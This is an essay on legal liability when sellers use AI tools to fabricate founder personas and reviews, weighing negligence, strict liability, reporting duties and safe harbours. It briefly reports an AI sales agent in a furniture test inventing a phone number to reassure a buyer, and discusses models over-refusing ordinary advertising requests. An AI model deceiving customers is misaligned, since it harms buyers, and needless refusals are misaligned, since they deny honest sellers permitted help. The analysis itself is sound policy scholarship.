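Ferguson wrote in the Rytr dissent that the law should punish people who use generative AI to "lie, cheat, and steal" just as it would if they had used quill and parchment. On this view, the seller should be liable because the seller knew that George did not exist. A toolmaker shares liability only if it built or promoted its product for deceit. Ferguson cites *Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held that companies distributing file-sharing software could be liable for their users' copyright infringement,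 even though the software had lawful uses, because they had distributed it intending to promote infringement.

The argument is strongest when the model's text does no harm until somebody misuses it. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) describe a user who asks a chatbot for a story about a robbery committed by a person named Brian Lee. If the user then forwards the story as fact, they argue, the user may be liable to the real Brian Lee, but the AI company should not be. A seller who asks for the life story of a retiring cap maker is in much the same position, because the seller also knows that the result is fiction.

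Ferguson's free speech argument relies partly on a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on newspapers' paper and ink, which are inputs to speech, as a writing tool is. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes uniform liability for AI providers whose users break securities law. It points out that a uniform rule would ignore differences between securities laws in the state of mind a plaintiff must prove.

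*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) explains the problem with holding only the user liable. It concerns sexual deepfakes, whose makers are hard to identify and usually "judgment proof", meaning they have no money for a victim to collect. The cap seller may have plenty of money, but it is in Guangzhou. If only the deceiver is liable, George's customers will nearly always bear the loss themselves.

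Ferguson's side can reply that a wrongdoer's escape is not evidence against anyone else. A van manufacturer, for example, doesn't have to pay for a burglary just because the burglar got away. This is a good reply for a supplier that had no way of knowing, but a poor one for a supplier that knew. Ferguson doesn't use it for suppliers that knew, and accepts in the dissent that a company is liable if it knows its customer will use the product to deceive.

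### Acting on a warning

A duty that begins with knowledge has support in economics as well as in cases like Waltham Watch. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to approve false accounts. Kraakman thought that this made sense under four conditions:

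- practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoer
- the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene
- the gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier
- the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost

The cap shop meets Kraakman's conditions about penalties and incentives. Model providers have trouble detecting fraud themselves, but a good complaint largely solves this, because a provider can check a reported account with little effort and loses only one subscription by closing it. The seller can still go elsewhere, so Kraakman's condition about other suppliers remains a problem, but a duty this light does not have to prevent much fraud to be worthwhile.

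Henderson and colleagues suggest a similar duty for false statements about people, under which a developer would have to respond once somebody notified it of a persistent error. They admit that the idea fits generative AI imperfectly, because a chatbot composes each answer afresh and there is often nothing to take down. For the cap shop, the provider could close the account instead.

The main objection is that a company can avoid the duty by avoiding knowledge. Henderson and colleagues warn that developers may decline to ask what their models produce or why. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes the same "head-in-the-sand" behaviour among the lawyers, bankers and accountants who are supposed to catch corporate fraud. Malicious complaints are a smaller worry. Henderson and colleagues note that people have abused the copyright takedown system, and a rival could easily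 report a genuine cap maker who is retiring.

The law should protect providers that check for deception. Henderson and colleagues argue that a developer should not face greater liability because it tried in good faith to remove false speech. The law could also judge a provider that never checks by what an ordinary check would have shown. Liability would then no longer depend only on what the provider knew, because the provider would have to take some care before anybody complained. To guard against malicious complaints, a provider can ask for evidence and let the seller respond before closing the account.

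### Reasonable care

A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Under one well-known version of this test, the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the harm, *L*. Suppose it would cost a chatbot's provider $100,000 a year to question anyone who asks the chatbot for customer reviews in bulk, and this would stop 10,000 sales like George's. At a loss of $45 each, the questioning would save buyers $450,000, so a careful provider would do it.

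Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for AI developers' liability. Foundation models have many different uses, and negligence is flexible enough to cover them. It also accounts for benefits to people other than the developer, which matters when a model helps far more honest shops than dishonest ones.

George's customers still could not recover their losses under ordinary negligence law because of the rule on pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan would relax that rule when a model causes economic injury through behaviour closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. If the behaviour resembled an intentional tort or a crime, the plaintiff could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

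Ramakrishnan's proposal would help people cheated by an AI sales agent more than people who buy from George. In Squire's furniture test, a model acting as the seller invented a phone number to reassure a wary buyer. A human seller who did that would be committing fraud, so the proposal would plausibly cover it. But a human copywriter who innocently wrote George's farewell letter on request would have done nothing wrong, so by the same comparison the chatbot hasn't either.

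Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through product liability. They would treat a generative tool as defective if it lacked basic safeguards, because its developer profits from it and is best placed to change it. Their proposal concerns sexual images of identifiable people, and they concede that product liability may not reach political deepfakes. It would be harder still to apply to a cap maker who isn't an identifiable person and who causes only financial loss. Their suggested remedy of making the company hand over its profits from the harm is still worth borrowing. It would recover part of one subscription from a chatbot's provider, and whatever an ad platform earned on George's adverts.

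A provider would say that the seller's fraud, not the model, caused the loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers the related defence that a user who jailbreaks a model, meaning tricks it past its safeguards, breaks the chain of causation. It would allow the defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a developer could benefit from its own weak safeguards. The cap seller doesn't need a jailbreak, so the provider would have to argue that ordinary fraud by a user was unforeseeable, which is difficult for companies that publish regular reports on such fraud.

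The more serious objection is that nobody yet knows what a careful provider does about shop copy, so providers may refuse too many requests. Henderson and colleagues fear that liability for defamation would produce models that say only positive things about people, or nothing about them. Similarly, a chatbot might refuse to mention retirement in an advert. Ramakrishnan also concedes that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because their research may become evidence against them.

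Henderson and colleagues propose a more definite test for false speech. They would hold a company liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing the risk, and would protect companies that followed agreed best practices. The AI LEAD Act would instead put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed, according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*. This makes sense where only the developer knows how the system works. It also gives the developer a stronger reason to refuse doubtful requests.

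### Whoever can avoid the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to avoid the question of what counts as careful. According to Hackney's *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* (2014), Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) held that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. He treated justice as a constraint on that goal rather than another cost to weigh.

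Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this into a test. A court would ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result, and would make that party pay. The court would not have to decide which precautions were worthwhile. If the chatbot's provider had to pay for the harm in every case like George's, it would have its own reason to find out whether checking bulk reviews costs less than the caps.

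Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) adds that a company liable only when careless can ignore the harm that remains after it has taken due care, so it does more of an activity than is good for society. Under strict liability, the company also pays for that remaining harm.

For AI tools, the effect could be large. Suppose that one chatbot user in 100,000 runs a shop like George's and sells 100 caps a month. The buyers lose $4,500 a month for each such seller, which averages 4.5 cents per user. Now suppose that one in five subscribers to a founder generator does the same. The average is $900 a month per subscriber, and a tool priced at $29 would have to close or start vetting its customers. Strict liability would separate the two products without any court having to decide which one was wrongful. (The proportions are invented, but they would have to be wildly wrong to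 reverse the result.)

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is a prominent advocate of using liability to govern AI. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discusses the old rule on "abnormally dangerous activities" alongside negligence and product liability. That rule imposes strict liability for work such as blasting, which can cause serious physical harm even when done carefully. It would not help here, because chatbots are in everyday use and George's caps injure nobody. A legislature would have to create strict liability for lost money.

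There are good reasons not to hold providers strictly liable. Henderson and colleagues believe that strict liability for false speech could shut down a promising industry, and Ramakrishnan argues that it gives too little weight to benefits the developer cannot charge for. The 4.5 cents figure suggests that caps alone would not put any provider out of business, but a provider that had to pay for every kind of fraud, including investment scams, would owe much more.

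The theory also fits fraud awkwardly. A fire destroys a kitchen, but a swindle moves $45 from a buyer to a seller. Strictly speaking, society loses only what the seller spends on deceiving and the buyer spends on checking, along with some trust in honest shops. Most people would rightly refuse to count the seller's gain as a benefit, but then the result depends partly on a judgment about justice, not only on adding up costs and benefits.

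Insurance is also a weaker reason than usual for making the AI company pay. Hackney describes Calabresi's interest in loss spreading, which assumes that a dollar matters less to a person who has more of them. Spreading the cost of a burned kitchen can save a family from ruin, but hardly anyone is ruined by losing $45, and handling the claim may cost more than that. Automatic refunds would also invite a new fraud, in which a seller generates a persona like George, buys the caps through friends and sends the bill to the AI company.

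Supporters of Calabresi's approach reply that the theory does not specify that the model provider should pay. An ad platform sees far more of the sale than the provider does, so it can compare the costs much better.

### Marks, records and reports

Some proposals would give providers specific duties instead of making them pay damages. Ramakrishnan thinks that lawsuits after the harm are inadequate on their own, and wants government institutions or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing risks. Laws on marking AI-generated content in the EU, California and China already impose such duties. Their great advantage is that a regulator can enforce them without proving that a particular model was used to sell a particular product.

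A duty to report suspicions would go further. Tuch discusses a plan by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, who borrowed it from money laundering law. Gatekeepers would have to tell a regulator about any client they suspected of wrongdoing, and would receive immunity if they did so and continued to act in good faith. They would not have to be sure or stop the client.

A duty to report suspicions suits a model provider, which often has grounds for suspicion but no way to confirm it. The provider could report an account that had ordered forty reviews for an unopened shop without deciding whether George, the merchant, exists. Tuch would also encourage gatekeepers to pool their information, because each may know too little to suspect anything alone.

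Immunity for reporting suspected fraud is difficult to design. Tuch points out that if courts read the immunity narrowly, filing a report could leave a gatekeeper worse off, because the report proves that the gatekeeper had noticed a warning sign. If courts read it broadly, a gatekeeper could file a report and then stop being careful. One compromise is to protect a provider from liability for making the report, but not for continuing to serve the account after the regulator confirms the fraud.

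These duties do little for people who have already bought a cap, and they also burden people who never buy one. Keeping records that could identify George's author means keeping records on novelists and everyone else who uses the chatbot. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* examines firms that the law requires to police other businesses. Such firms help poorly funded regulators, but badly designed rules can leave the firms with broad, unaccountable power. A small seller reported by a chatbot company might never learn why a payment account closed. Limiting reports to accounts with specific signs of fraud, and giving the seller a way to respond, would reduce the problem, but regulators would receive fewer reports.

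### The companies that handle the money

The case for putting the loss on ad platforms and payment firms rests largely on Kraakman's condition that wrongdoers can't easily switch to another supplier. A seller can quickly replace a chatbot or do without one, but it's much harder to do without a company that shows the advert to thousands of strangers or one that takes their card payments. These companies also earn more as the fraud sells more, so they have less reason than the model provider to intervene voluntarily. The EU's new payment rules take this approach to bank impersonation, under which a bank may recover some refunds from a platform that ignored a warning.

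Stricter liability would affect more than a platform's profits. Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, examine its effects on prices, terms, business models and investment, and emphasise that some are unintended. A platform that had to refund George's customers would probably charge new advertisers more or turn some away. A real cap maker opening his first online shop to sell off his last stock would look very like George, with a new account, an old man's portrait and a closing date.

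A platform can ask for identification before it refuses anyone, which takes an honest craftsman a few minutes. Taiwan's experience with verified advertisers suggests that this works. Some of the blocked adverts moved to other countries, but that did not put them back in front of Taiwanese buyers. By contrast, a seller who switches from a closed chatbot to an open-weight model still shows the same buyers the same George persona.

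Tuch argues that gaps can open between gatekeepers who work on the same transaction, which is a reason not to rely on the money alone. A model provider that owed no duty would have no reason to answer a platform's questions about George's letter, even though it could do so with little effort.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for AI developers who volunteer for inspection. Government would authorise several private bodies, which would compete to certify that developers met a heightened standard of care. Ball's examples of safeguards include monitoring for illicit requests. A certified developer would gain protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse.

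Ball counts loss of property through fraud among the gravest harms that the plan should address. The protection would therefore apply to the cap buyer's tort claim for aiding and abetting fraud. It would not apply to claims under consumer protection statutes, so a state attorney general could still sue. This is a reasonable exchange for a $45 loss, because few buyers would bring the tort claim anyway. A certified provider might ignore a specific warning, but a statute could address that by withdrawing the protection once the provider knew about the fraud.

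The effect of any duty on developers depends heavily on who checks compliance. A working paper summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues against strict liability for "AI-gatekeepers", the law firms, auditors and newer companies that help businesses show that they comply with AI rules. Some scholars favour strict liability for gatekeepers in financial markets, but the paper recommends transparency and governance rules for AI-gatekeepers instead. If neither the developer nor the gatekeeper is liable, a buyer who can't find the seller has nobody to sue.

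Two bills have proposed protection of this sort, but neither is law. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, if the developers publish information about how their models work and do not act recklessly. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has shown no sign of progress since. California's SB 813, which stalled in committee in 2025, came closer to Ball's plan. Private bodies would have certified developers, giving them an advantage in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

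Neither bill would have changed much for George's customers, because the federal one doesn't cover the kind of user involved and the Californian one didn't cover the kind of loss they suffered. State legislators are unlikely to stop trying. They introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Developers want one certificate that protects them everywhere, but a state can protect them only from its own law, so this would take an act of Congress.

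### The facts that divide them

Much of this disagreement comes from different guesses about the same few facts. The calculation about bulk reviews left two of them out. Some of the 10,000 sales would happen even if the provider made the check, and the check would inconvenience honest sellers. A fuller version of the test is:

*S* × *L* × (1 − *d*) > *C* + *H* × *h*

Here *S* is the number of fraudulent sales that the check stops at this provider, *L* is the loss on each, and *d* is the share of those sales that sellers make anyway by other means. *C* is the provider's cost, *H* is the number of honest requests that the check obstructs, and *h* is the cost of each obstruction. If the check obstructs 50,000 honest requests at $2 each, the right-hand side, including *C*, is $200,000. The left-hand side is $450,000 if *d* is zero, so the check is worthwhile as long as *d* is below about 56%.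 If each obstruction costs an honest seller $5, the limit falls to about 22%.

The value of *d* depends partly on how much AI adds to this kind of fraud, which nobody has measured well. A seller who could have written George's letter in ten minutes will do so if the chatbot refuses. Ferguson's comparison with pencils assumes that most sellers are like this. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues assume the reverse about deepfakes, arguing that the problem would be much smaller without the developers' technology. They are probably right about convincing fake videos of real people, but Ferguson's assumption is more plausible for a farewell letter. George's portrait falls somewhere in between.

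Open-weight models raise *d* further because the most determined sellers can move to them. Other sellers will give up or use a hosted service that can still check them, so *d* lies between 0 and 1.

People who argue that refusals hurt small businesses often also argue that users can easily switch to another chatbot. These claims are in tension, because if a cheat can easily switch, so can an honest cap maker. The easier it is to switch, the less fraud a refusal prevents and the less it hurts honest sellers. Refusals also burden small sellers more than large ones, because a large brand has an agency to write its adverts while a retiring craftsman may have only the chatbot.

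The choice between a duty of care and a duty to act on warnings depends mostly on what the provider can know, because no amount of care will distinguish an honest seller's request from a dishonest seller's identical one. Some precautions avoid this problem by treating every seller alike. For instance, a chatbot could leave the facts in the farewell letter blank, at a cost *h* of only a few cents. A dishonest seller can fill in the blanks too, so the precaution won't stop many dishonest sales, but it costs so little that it could still pass the test.

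### Three products compared

The table applies each approach to a general chatbot, a generator of founder stories and testimonials, and an ad platform's built-in writing tool.

| Approach | General chatbot | Founder and testimonial generator | Ad platform's built-in writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deceiver answers | No duty | Liable if built or promoted for deceit | Usually no duty, but may answer for claims it adds |
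| Act on knowledge | Close the account after a specific warning | Liable without a complaint if its own marketing shows the purpose | Stop the advert and check linked accounts |
| Reasonable care | Leave facts blank; question bulk reviews | Write up only what real founders and customers supply | Ask for support before adding a factual claim |
| Strict liability | Pays a little per user; a poor choice of payer | Probably closes or vets its customers | Pays and can charge risky advertisers more |
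| Marks, records and reports | Mark images and long text; report strong suspicions | The same, and keep a customer list | The same, and keep each advert's final version |
| Ad platforms and payment firms pay | Nothing, unless it sells adverts or takes payments | Nothing, unless it takes payments for the shops | Pays, whoever wrote the advert |

The ad platform's writing tool does not fit neatly into the first row because the platform may itself be a deceiver if the tool adds false claims, as Meta's allegedly did in *Bouck*. The platform could then be liable even under a rule that holds only deceivers liable.

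The founder generator is the one product that does badly under nearly every approach. Its operator can hardly claim not to know about a use that its own adverts describe. Reasonable care would require a completely different product, one that asks a real customer what they bought and what they thought of it, and writes up only the answers. The operator could sell that, though probably to different customers. A record-keeping duty would also be unusually useful here, because a list of the operator's customers is close to a list of shops with invented founders. A customer list for a general chatbot would be nearly useless to investigators and would seriously intrude on other users' privacy.

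Strict liability would suit the ad platform better than the chatbot's provider because the platform can set a price for each advertiser. Meta now charges suspected fraudsters extra and keeps the money. If it had to refund buyers, the surcharge would work like an insurance premium, and Meta would soon lose money on an advertiser whose customers kept claiming refunds.

Under the last approach, the platform would owe the buyer the same refund whether the seller uploaded George's biography or the platform's tool made it up, so the buyer would not have to obtain the prompts to find out which had happened. The refund also would not depend on which chatbot the seller used, and it would cover a persona generated by an open-weight model on a laptop.
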